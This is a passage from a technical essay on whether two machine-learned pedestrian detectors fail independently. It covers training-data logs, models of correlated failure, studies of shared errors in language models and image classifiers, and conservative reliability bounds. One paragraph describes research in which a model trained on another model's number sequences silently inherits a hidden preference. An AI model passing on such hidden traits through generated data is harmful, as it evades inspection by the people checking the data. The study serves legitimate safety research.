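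The system does not certify the weights that training starts from. Suppose Supplier B logged its own training but began with a published image network that had already learned from A's images. A search of the log would find none of A's images but would miss their influence through the network. To detect that influence, B would need a log of every earlier stage of training, back to random weights.

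The search also finds only exact matches, so it can miss a text with frequent small edits and will almost certainly miss a paraphrase. Liu and Sharma tested the system only on language models, but hashes of image files would have the same weakness.

An assessor with access to the logged data itself could do better by searching it for near-duplicates with perceptual hashes or embeddings. The log would then be a nearly complete list of what B had trained on, including datasets B would otherwise have left off.

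Neither detector in the running example has such a log, and B could obtain one only by training again.

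## Why channels with no shared data can still fail together

Suppose Supplier B retrains its detector, this time with a complete log, and the log shows that it used nothing Supplier A ever had. The assessor would then know that the detectors share no data, but would still have to show that they miss different pedestrians. There is reason to doubt that they do, because some frames are harder than others for any detector.

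### Hard inputs and the variance term

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee worked out how this affects redundancy, for programs that separate teams write to one specification. The same argument applies to learned channels. Imagine every pedestrian detector that a competent supplier might have built, each from its own data. Let θ(x) (theta) be the fraction of them that would miss the pedestrian in frame x. If the assessor picks two of these detectors at random and separately, both miss frame x with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all frames. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

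joint failure = p² + Var(θ)

where p, the average of θ(x), is the miss rate of a typical detector. A variance is never negative, so pairs built in this way cannot on average do better than the product rule. They match it only if every frame is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of frames are hard, perhaps because the pedestrian is half hidden at dusk, and that each detector misses 1 in 100 of those and none of the others. Each detector's miss rate p is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 1e-4, as in the running example. Both detectors miss in 0.01 × 0.01² = 1e-6 of all frames, which is 100 times the product of their miss rates, 1e-8. The correlation between their errors is about 0.01, even though the detectors share no data and their misses are independent on any given frame.

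More generally, if all the misses fall evenly on a fraction h of the frames, the joint failure rate is p²/h. The table keeps p at 1e-4 and varies h.

| Share of frames that are hard | Chance of a miss on a hard frame | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 1e-8 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 2e-8 | 2 |
| 1% | 1% | 1e-6 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1e-5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1e-4 | 10,000 |

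The joint miss rate stays within a factor of two of the product of the channels' individual miss rates only if the misses are spread over at least half of all frames. A good detector's misses are unlikely to be spread that widely, because training removes most of the misses on ordinary frames and those that remain tend to be on difficult ones.

The same reasoning shows how much a perfect test for shared data could achieve. Let θ(x, D) be the chance that a detector trained on dataset D misses frame x, so that θ(x) is its average over the datasets a supplier might have collected. If both detectors learn from the same randomly chosen dataset, then

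joint failure = p² + Var(θ) + average over x of Var_D(θ(x, D))

The last term is the extra joint failure caused by sharing the dataset. It is large when the choice of dataset determines which frames a detector misses. Proof that the detectors share no data would let us drop that term but would not change Var(θ).

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to channels built by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

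joint failure = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be zero and, unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If the frames that are hard for one method are easy for the other, both methods fail together less often than the product rule predicts. This is the theoretical case for combining, say, an ordinary camera with a thermal one.

The methods have to differ a lot, though. Suppose each detector has trouble with 1% of frames, as before, but the detectors use different methods and only half of one detector's hard frames are also hard for the other. Joint failure is then 0.005 × 0.01² = 5e-7, still 50 times the product of their individual failure rates. For joint failure to be within a factor of two of that product, no more than 2% of one detector's hard frames can also be hard for the other.

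Separate training data may not much change which inputs are difficult for each channel. If both suppliers film similar streets and train similar networks, θ_A and θ_B could be nearly the same function even though the suppliers share no images.

### Separately written programs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The programmers did not communicate, and each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

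In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with language models that write and run code. They asked 23 models to write the program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 test cases. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

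Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of these 121 pairs, the two programs came from different companies' tools or were written in different programming languages.

Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification required. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, thin triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programmers could easily make this mistake without copying each other. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles.

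Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. One bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of that original average, and two better programs could outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed, so a particular group can do very well even when failures are correlated across the whole population.

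A broader experiment found smaller gains. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%. Majority voting among five programs raised the chance of a completely correct result from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%.

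Nogueira and colleagues calculated the independent baseline as if all the tests of a problem were equally hard, which they point out is not true. Hard tests alone could therefore account for some of the excess over that baseline. This would weaken an argument that the models had copied from a common source. It matters less for redundancy, because a joint failure does the same damage whether it comes from common training or from a hard input.

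### Image classifiers with separate training images

The most direct test of the independence step is to train two models on separate data and count how often both are wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues did this with handwritten letters from EMNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained pairs of small networks either on the same images or on two sets with no images in common. They also varied whether the two networks had the same architecture and whether their starting weights were drawn in the same way.

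Architecture and starting weights made almost no difference to the error correlation. Separating the images reduced it modestly, from 0.71 to 0.58 on EMNIST and from about 0.74 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10. A statistical test rejected independence for every combination.

The table shows pairs that differed in both architecture and starting weights. The last two columns come from the correlation formula, under the assumption that the two networks in each pair were equally accurate.

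| Training images | Error correlation | Error rate of one network | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, same | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| EMNIST, separate | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, same | 0.74 | 27.9% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10, separate | 0.65 | 33.7% | 25.9% | 11.4% |

Separating the data did not make the pairs safer. On EMNIST, both networks were wrong on the same image about as often as before. On CIFAR-10, this happened more often because the individual networks had become less accurate. That loss of accuracy is puzzling, since Gottschalk and colleagues report that every network trained on half of the available images, which should have kept their accuracy the same. Something besides the separation may therefore have changed, so the exact size of the fall in correlation is uncertain.

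The researchers also checked whether the correlation would disappear among images of similar difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model implies. They measured difficulty by the networks' uncertainty and sorted the test images into eight equal groups. With separate training data, the correlation was 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10 in the most uncertain group, and it rose to nearly 1 in the most confident group. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Some of those images may have had the wrong label. Either way, a monitor that flags uncertain outputs would not have caught these joint errors.

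Gottschalk and colleagues added a training penalty for repeating the other network's errors, which helped a little. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on EMNIST to about 0.5 and raised the combined pair's accuracy by nearly one percentage point. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the individual networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different views worked better. In another experiment, five networks learned to recognise three-dimensional digits, each from its own viewing angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, even though all five had trained on the same digits. At least one network was right on 97% of the test digits. Given the networks' individual accuracies, that figure would have been more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent.

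These networks had only two or three convolutional layers (layers that detect small patterns across an image) and classified tiny pictures. The results may not hold for large detectors, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the findings do not apply directly to combinations such as a camera with radar.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made an earlier comparison of larger image classifiers in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They collected 82 models and compared a standard ImageNet network with others that differed from it in increasingly basic ways. For most comparisons they used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in quality would not distort the result. The errors overlapped most when only the random starting weights differed, less when the training settings differed, less again with another architecture or training objective, and least with another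 dataset.

This is more encouraging for an assessor because it suggests that data from a truly different source can make models' errors less similar. One model trained on captioned web images did better on man-made objects, while the standard network did better on nature. But the models with the least similar errors usually differed in training objective as well as data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues changed the source of the data, while Gottschalk and colleagues divided a single collection in two. Two suppliers' separate footage of similar streets may be more like the two halves of that collection.

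### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Many more comparisons exist for language models, because public leaderboards record their answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

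The random baseline is probably too low, because models don't choose all wrong options equally often. If one of three wrong options accounts for 75% of all mistakes and the others for 12.5% each, two unrelated models with no shared data will choose the same wrong option about 59% of the time when both are wrong, which is close to the observed 60%.

The measure also differs from the correlation in a redundancy calculation. It is calculated only on questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong. Two detectors that either see a pedestrian or don't can miss in only one way, so they always agree when both miss. Agreement on the wrong answer matters more in systems that rely on a monitor to compare their channels.

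Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One explanation is that better models get only the hard questions wrong. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' programs failed in ways less like those of other models, so greater accuracy does not always make errors more similar.

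Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Such close agreement is hard to explain by the questions' difficulty alone, and it suggests that comparing errors can sometimes reveal a link that the documentation omits.

The way a test is run can also create apparent connections. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. Such a group might reflect a gap in knowledge that several models share. After overall skill, the strongest pattern came from the answer letters. One small model chose "A" in 81% of its replies, so it scored well on questions whose correct answer was "A", regardless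 of their content. When Ali moved the correct answers to other letters, the pattern followed the letters, not the questions.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions. The remaining tendency to fail together was weak and depended largely on two pairs of near-identical models, such as successive releases of the same one. Ali did not test whether shared training data caused those pairs to fail together.

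Errors in the test labels could have a similar effect on the two detectors. Suppose that one test frame in a million has a box around a pedestrian who is not there. Both detectors correctly report nothing, and the test counts a joint miss. This alone would give an apparent joint failure rate of 1e-6, 100 times the product.

Developers of most language models do not publish their training data, so nobody knows how much of it any two of these models share. The results show that errors overlap, but not how much of the overlap comes from shared data. The programs that people wrote in 1986 also failed together, even though the programmers had no training dataset.

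### Influences that leave no common record

Hard inputs affect every channel, while other common causes affect only some channels and may leave no shared record for a test to find.

Labelling rules are one example, such as a shared annotation firm's rule to skip half-hidden pedestrians. Let c be the fraction of each detector's misses that comes from the rule, and suppose the other misses are independent. Then

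joint failure ≈ cp + ((1 − c)p)²

With p = 1e-4, the rule needs to cause only 1% of the misses to bring joint failure to about 1e-6. If the same firm also labelled the test frames, even a direct count of joint failures would leave out these misses, because the labels would not mark anything to detect in those frames. Asking both suppliers who labelled their images, and under what rules, could reveal more than any search of the images.

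A shared pretrained network can also give both detectors the same weaknesses, though direct evidence for this is limited. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, adapted eight published image networks to four different tasks. They found that a network with a low error rate on one task, such as classifying satellite images, tended to have a low error rate on others, such as classifying photographs of clothing. This shows that some starting networks are better than others in general, but not that two detectors built from the same network miss the same pedestrians, because the study compared average error rates rather than errors on individual images. It also used only 2,000 training images per task.

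Data generated by a model is a third route to shared failure. If both suppliers filled in rare scenes with the same image generator, and the generator almost never draws people crouching, neither detector will learn much about crouching people from those scenes. The suppliers may still have no generated image in common, since the generator can produce a new one every time. Similarly, if both used the same model to draw the first boxes on their footage, pedestrians the model overlooked may be missing from both sets of labels.

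Generated data can also transmit traits that are not visible in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers, which never mentioned owls, also began to prefer them. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had started from different base models. The researchers showed a related effect in a small handwritten-digit classifier. If this can happen with detectors, two suppliers' detectors built from the same published network could both pick up a weakness from a third model's output, and inspecting the images would not reveal it.

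### Why the size of an overlap does not determine dependence

Sharing data also does not always make channels fail together. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Two convolutional networks made very similar errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other models, such as a logistic regression and a random forest (a large set of decision trees). In the comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, changing the training objective made errors less similar even with the same dataset, though the evidence comes from only two models.

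Shared data can make a pair of detectors safer. Suppose both suppliers add the same well-labelled collection of half-hidden pedestrians, and each detector's miss rate falls from 1e-4 to 1e-5. Because the detectors learned from the same images, the second now misses 10% of the pedestrians that the first misses, up from 1%. The error correlation has risen from about 0.01 to about 0.1, but the joint failure rate is still 1e-6. If the second detector missed only 5% of those pedestrians, the joint failure rate would be half its original value, even though the correlation would be five times as high. An assessor who insisted on separate data would have rejected this improvement.

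A very small overlap can do much more harm than a large one. Suppose the suppliers share 100,000 images of people on open pavements in daylight, all correctly labelled. Almost any other daylight images would have taught the detectors the same thing, so the overlap hardly affects which pedestrians they miss.

Now suppose the suppliers share only 50 images, or 0.025% of Supplier A's 200,000, but these are the only images either has of road workers kneeling beside a van. A software error labelled every worker in them as a traffic cone. If kneeling workers appear in one of every 100,000 frames that contain a pedestrian, and both detectors learn to treat them as cones, the joint failure rate is at least 1e-5, or 1,000 times the product. A test of all 200,000 images at 5% power could miss as many as 58 shared images and still find none, so it could miss all 50 of these.

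## What a negative result is worth in a redundancy calculation

The assessor still has to estimate how often the two pedestrian detectors miss the same pedestrian. Suppose the only evidence is a negative result from a membership test with 40% power and a 5% false-positive rate. That result lowered the probability of shared training data from 50% to x = 39%.

In the worst case, detectors that share data miss exactly the same pedestrians, so the pair fails as often as one detector alone, at rate p. If they share nothing, assume for now that they fail independently, at rate p². The probability of joint failure is then at most

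p_system = xp + (1 − x)p²

With p = 0.0001 and x = 0.39, the bound is about 3.9e-5, compared with the 1e-8 that the product rule gives. At 20 frames per second with a pedestrian always in view, the pair would miss one about every 21 minutes instead of every 1,400 hours. With no test at all, x would be 0.5 and the bound 5e-5, so the negative result lowers the bound by less than a quarter.

Complete joint failure is an extreme assumption. If sharing data produced a correlation of only 0.01, the joint failure rate with sharing would be 1.01e-6, and the bound would fall to about 4e-7, which is still 40 times the product of the channels' individual failure rates.

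Both calculations rest on the generous assumption that detectors with no shared data fail independently. In the earlier example of hard frames, two such detectors both missed at a rate of 1e-6. The last column of the table uses that rate for the case where nothing is shared.

| Remaining doubt x | Sharing causes complete joint failure | Sharing causes a correlation of 0.01 | Complete joint failure if shared, hard frames if not |
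|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no test) | 5.0e-5 | 5.1e-7 | 5.1e-5 |
| 39% (40% power) | 3.9e-5 | 4.0e-7 | 3.9e-5 |
| 5% (95% power) | 5.0e-6 | 6.0e-8 | 6.0e-6 |
| 0.09% (99.9% power) | 1.0e-7 | 1.1e-8 | 1.1e-6 |
| 0 (certainty) | 1.0e-8 | 1.0e-8 | 1.0e-6 |

In the last column, even certainty that the detectors share nothing leaves the joint failure rate at 100 times the product.

### The power that a strong claim needs

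To claim a joint failure rate of 1e-7 under the worst case, the assessor needs x to be below about 0.09%. If the assessor starts from even odds that the channels share training data, this requires a test with about 99.9% power at a 5% false-positive rate. If the assessor starts at 90%, because most suppliers use the same few public datasets, the required power rises to about 99.99%. Under the milder assumption, x can be as high as 9%, but the test still needs about 91% power when starting from even odds.

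Such a small x also leaves almost no room for mistakes in the assessor's reasoning. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) divides the probability of a disaster into two parts, one for the case where the safety argument is sound and one for the case where it is not. When the argument gives a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than that figure. The paper's example is the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. Experts had overlooked a significant flaw in the safety argument for an earlier collider, so the paper calls it very bold to assume an error rate much below 1 in 1,000.

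The same rate would be a serious problem here. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 audits of training data contains an error that makes the result worthless, such as measuring power on the wrong kind of model. In those cases the assessor should still be at 50%. This alone adds 0.0005 to x, more than half of the 0.0009 allowed.

Other doubts add to the total. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) added up the doubts about the separate claims in a fragment of a safety argument. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, every claim needed at least 95% confidence, and if one had exactly 95%, all the others had to be certain. The paper cites Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion that reliable absolute probabilities often can't be achieved in practice. An assessor who reports x = 0.0009 is probably claiming more precision than anyone could defend.

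### Conservative reasoning about doubt

Safety engineers developed this kind of calculation for ordinary software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, considered an expert who can say only one thing about a program: with confidence 1 − x, its probability of failure is below y. The most pessimistic belief consistent with that statement puts the failure probability at exactly y if the expert is right and at 1 if not. The expert can then safely use

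y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

as the probability of failure. This number is never smaller than the doubt x. To claim 1e-3, the expert needs 99.91% confidence that the true figure is below 1e-4.

Redundancy reduces the effect of doubt about independence, because a pair that brakes when either detector sees a pedestrian cannot miss more often than its better detector. The doubt is therefore multiplied by that detector's miss rate, 0.0001, instead of by 1.

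Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) derived the two-channel formula given above in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*. Their doubt, d, is the probability that the channels fail together more often than the product rule predicts for any reason, including hard inputs, common labelling rules and shared records. Using x in place of d assumes that shared data is the only possible cause of dependence.

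Littlewood and Povyakalo also explain why the claim should be "not worse than independent". Dependence ranges from channels that never fail together to channels that always do, and independence is a single point in that range. The two researchers had met engineers willing to say they were 90% confident that two channels were independent, but a belief spread over a continuous range assigns zero probability to any single point.

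Failure-free tests of the complete pair reduce the doubt, because detectors that often failed together would probably have done so during the tests. For two channels with failure rates of 1e-4 and a target of 1e-6, the formula allows a doubt of about 1% before any testing. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculated that the allowable doubt rises to 2.6% after 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act, here frames with a pedestrian) without a system failure, 12.4% after 50,000 and 22.9% after 100,000. They suggest that regulators work backwards, calculating how small the doubt must be for a developer's claim to hold and then asking whether the evidence justifies so little doubt.

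Their formula can also be used to estimate how much testing the negative result saves. A claim of 1e-6 needs about 281,000 frames without a joint miss when the doubt is 50%, and about 194,000 when it is 39%. The negative result therefore saves about 87,000 test frames if shared data is the only source of doubt. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that labelling one driving frame costs €0.78 to €22.50, based on German wages in 2019, so the saving would be between about €67,000 and €2 million.

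This saving depends on accepting a bound that applies to the average over the assessor's beliefs, which is a weaker guarantee than a 95% confidence limit. The frames must also represent real driving and be independent of one another, and their labels must not come from an annotation firm that both suppliers used.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) argues that the method is only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow, in response to engineers' common objection that these worst cases are too pessimistic. An unfavourable answer means that the evidence has not ruled out an unfavourable possibility. Anyone who finds complete joint failure of the detectors implausible can use a smaller figure if they have evidence for it.

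Sometimes it is easier to revise a safety case so that it needs a weaker claim than to prove the stronger one. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The original safety case required the software in the primary protection system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. Later tests of the software supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

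A form of the product rule can also hold when the second channel is simple. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues multiply the first channel's failure probability by the probability that the second channel is not perfect, which gives a conservative bound without assuming independent failures. This works only if the second channel is simple enough that it might have no faults, which rules out a detector known to miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

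### Wording the claim

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with learned components. The templates record "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim, which the developer must address. Possible shared training data would be one defeater for a claim of independence. A negative test result partly answers that doubt but leaves others to address, such as the possibility that some inputs are hard for all the channels.

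Some of the sample claims in the templates, which Bloomfield and colleagues call rather speculative, show how much can depend on a claim of independence. In one, two cameras have detection algorithms that each find 85% of objects. If tests show that their failures are independent, the developer may claim that both miss a vehicle 2% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.6, close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between small image classifiers, both would miss it about 10% of the time. Another sample claim is "Sensor failures have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence". Littlewood and Povyakalo criticise this kind of claim about a single point.

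The table gives wording for four claims about the detectors, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Sample wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap detected | "A membership test on 10,000 of Supplier A's images, with 5% power and a 1% false-positive rate, found no more positives than chance would produce." | Both error rates, measured on comparable models and matched images |
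| Overlap below a bound | "With 95% confidence, Supplier B trained on less than 4.1% of the exact images that Supplier A kept." | A random sample of those images, and error rates known precisely enough for the bound |
| Dataset not used | "No stage of training Supplier B's detector used this dataset or any copy within the stated distance of it." | A verified training log back to random weights, with a near-duplicate search of the logged data |
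| Failures not worse than independent | "In the stated driving conditions, the detectors miss together no more often than the product of their separate miss rates." | Enough representative test frames to bound the joint failure rate itself |

A report should also list every test the assessor ran, including those with positive or unclear results. Otherwise a supplier could commission ten weak tests and submit only the negative ones.

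The wording "no evidence of shared data was found" fits none of the rows because it omits the power of the test. It would be equally true if the assessor had never looked. Even the third claim, the strongest about data, does not cover labelling rules or hard inputs, so it cannot replace the fourth.

### Counting joint failures

An assessor can measure how often the detectors fail together, but the number of frames required makes this difficult. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many frames it takes to show that ρ is small enough for the product rule, meaning no larger than about p.

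If the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured on N frames varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√N. The margin of error is z/√N, where z depends on the confidence level. This margin must be no larger than p, which is the square root of the joint failure rate to be claimed, p_tol. Therefore

N ≈ z² / p_tol

For 95% confidence, Gottschalk and colleagues use z² = 2.706, the value for a one-sided test, which gives about 270 million frames for a claim of 1e-8. The two-sided interval in their derivation would need z² = 3.84, or 384 million frames. Testing the whole system directly takes about 300 million frames.

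The numbers are similar because both methods depend on counting joint misses. When misses are rare, the measured correlation is roughly the fraction of frames that both detectors miss minus p², all divided by p. In 270 million frames, two independent detectors would miss together only about three times. The normal approximation behind the formula is unreliable with so few events, so the result is only a rough guide.

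At Gottschalk and colleagues' lowest price, labelling 300 million frames would cost about €230 million. A claim of 1e-6 needs 3 million frames without a joint miss, which would cost about €2.3 million to label. A carmaker might be able to afford that, but the claim is 100 times weaker than the one the product rule seemed to support.

Refuting independence takes much less data than establishing it. Suppose Supplier A lists 100 pedestrians that its detector missed, and the assessor runs Supplier B's detector on those frames. If the two detectors fail independently, the chance that B's misses even one of them is about 1%, so a single joint miss would be fairly strong evidence against independence. No joint misses in 100 would show only that B's detector misses fewer than about 3% of the pedestrians that A's misses, which is far above the required 0.01%.

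The list must be a fair sample of A's misses. Engineers often find a detector's mistakes by looking for frames where another detector disagrees with it. A list made that way leaves out pedestrians that both detectors missed. If the other detector resembles B's, these will include many of the joint misses the assessor is looking for.

The suppliers may want to retrain a detector after a joint miss and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites Littlewood and Wright's result that, for ordinary software, restarting is less cautious than keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming the repair changed nothing. Retraining complicates this because it can change a detector's output on any frame, including frames it previously got right.

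### Assuming a dependence factor

A developer can also drop the claim of independence and assume a value for ρ, much as hardware engineers do with the beta factor. The table shows the consequences. The second column keeps each detector's miss rate at 1e-4. The other columns give the miss rate each detector would need for the pair to reach 1e-6, and the number of failure-free frames each detector would need to demonstrate that rate, with 95% confidence in the two claims together.

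| Assumed ρ | Joint failure rate at p = 1e-4 | Miss rate each detector needs | Test frames per detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e-8 | 1e-3 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 1e-6 | 9.9e-5 | 37,000 |
| 0.1 | 1e-5 | 1e-5 | 370,000 |
| 0.5 | 5e-5 | 2e-6 | 1.8 million |

At ρ = 0.5, testing the detectors on separate sets of frames takes about 3.7 million frames in total, more than the 3 million needed to test the pair directly. The second detector still halves the number of missed pedestrians, but it no longer reduces the testing needed.

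Justifying the correlation value is harder. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rarely found in nature. They measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of small image classifiers. If those values applied to the two detectors, the joint failure rate would be 6e-5 to 7e-5. However, those classifiers made mistakes far more often than the detectors, and nobody appears to have measured the correlation for pedestrian detectors that miss 1 in 10,000.

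A correlation measured on early versions of the detectors, which make plenty of mistakes, could be too optimistic an estimate for improved versions. Ashmore and colleagues cite a study of more than 36,000 programs in which the benefit of combining versions shrank as the individual versions became more reliable.

A negative test for shared data would hardly change the assumed factor. Suppose the assessor takes Gottschalk and colleagues' two correlations for handwritten letters, 0.71 with shared training images and 0.58 with separate ones, and averages them, weighted by the probability of sharing. If a negative test lowers that probability from 50% to 39%, the factor falls from about 0.645 to 0.63 and the joint failure rate falls by about 2%.

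Developers could try to score how the channels were built, as engineers do to estimate beta, giving points for separate footage, annotators and pretrained networks. Ashmore and colleagues quote a warning in IEC 61508 that, for software, no algorithm for combining protective measures will be correct for every application. They also describe how Boeing tried to have separate teams write different versions of flight control software, but the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. A score based on the original plan would have overstated that independence.

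Calibrating such a score for detectors would require training many pairs with known amounts of shared data, labelling and pretraining, and counting their joint misses. No such calibration appears to have been published for driving systems. Until one is, a developer might do better to take no numerical credit for diversity. Airbus did this with the A320, whose flight control computers run four different programs. According to Ashmore and colleagues, it treated the differences as an extra precaution and did not relax the quality required of any of the four programs. For the car, each detector would then have to be safe enough on its own.

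### Reasons to run the tests anyway

Tests for shared data are still worth running, mainly because they might be positive. With even odds of sharing, 40% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 22% of tests come back positive, and nearly nine in ten of those positives are correct. If a developer's case for independence relies mainly on separate training data, confirmed sharing means the developer needs another argument, although it does not prove that the detectors miss the same pedestrians.

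The tests can also take much less work than labelling millions of frames. A search for exact copies needs little more than a list of file hashes, although a membership test with many reference models can take a lot of computation.

A negative result can help the assessor decide where to look next. If a thorough search of all of Supplier B's listed datasets finds no duplicates, searching the same files again would add little. The assessor would learn more by asking both suppliers which annotation firm they used, which pretrained network they started from and whether they generated any images.

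The assessor can use the answers to design a small test of joint failures. If both suppliers bought footage from an operator that rarely filmed roadworks, the assessor can stage scenes with workers standing, bending and kneeling beside a van. Such workers are rare in ordinary footage, but a few dozen staged frames would probably expose an error like the earlier one, in which both detectors mistook workers for traffic cones.
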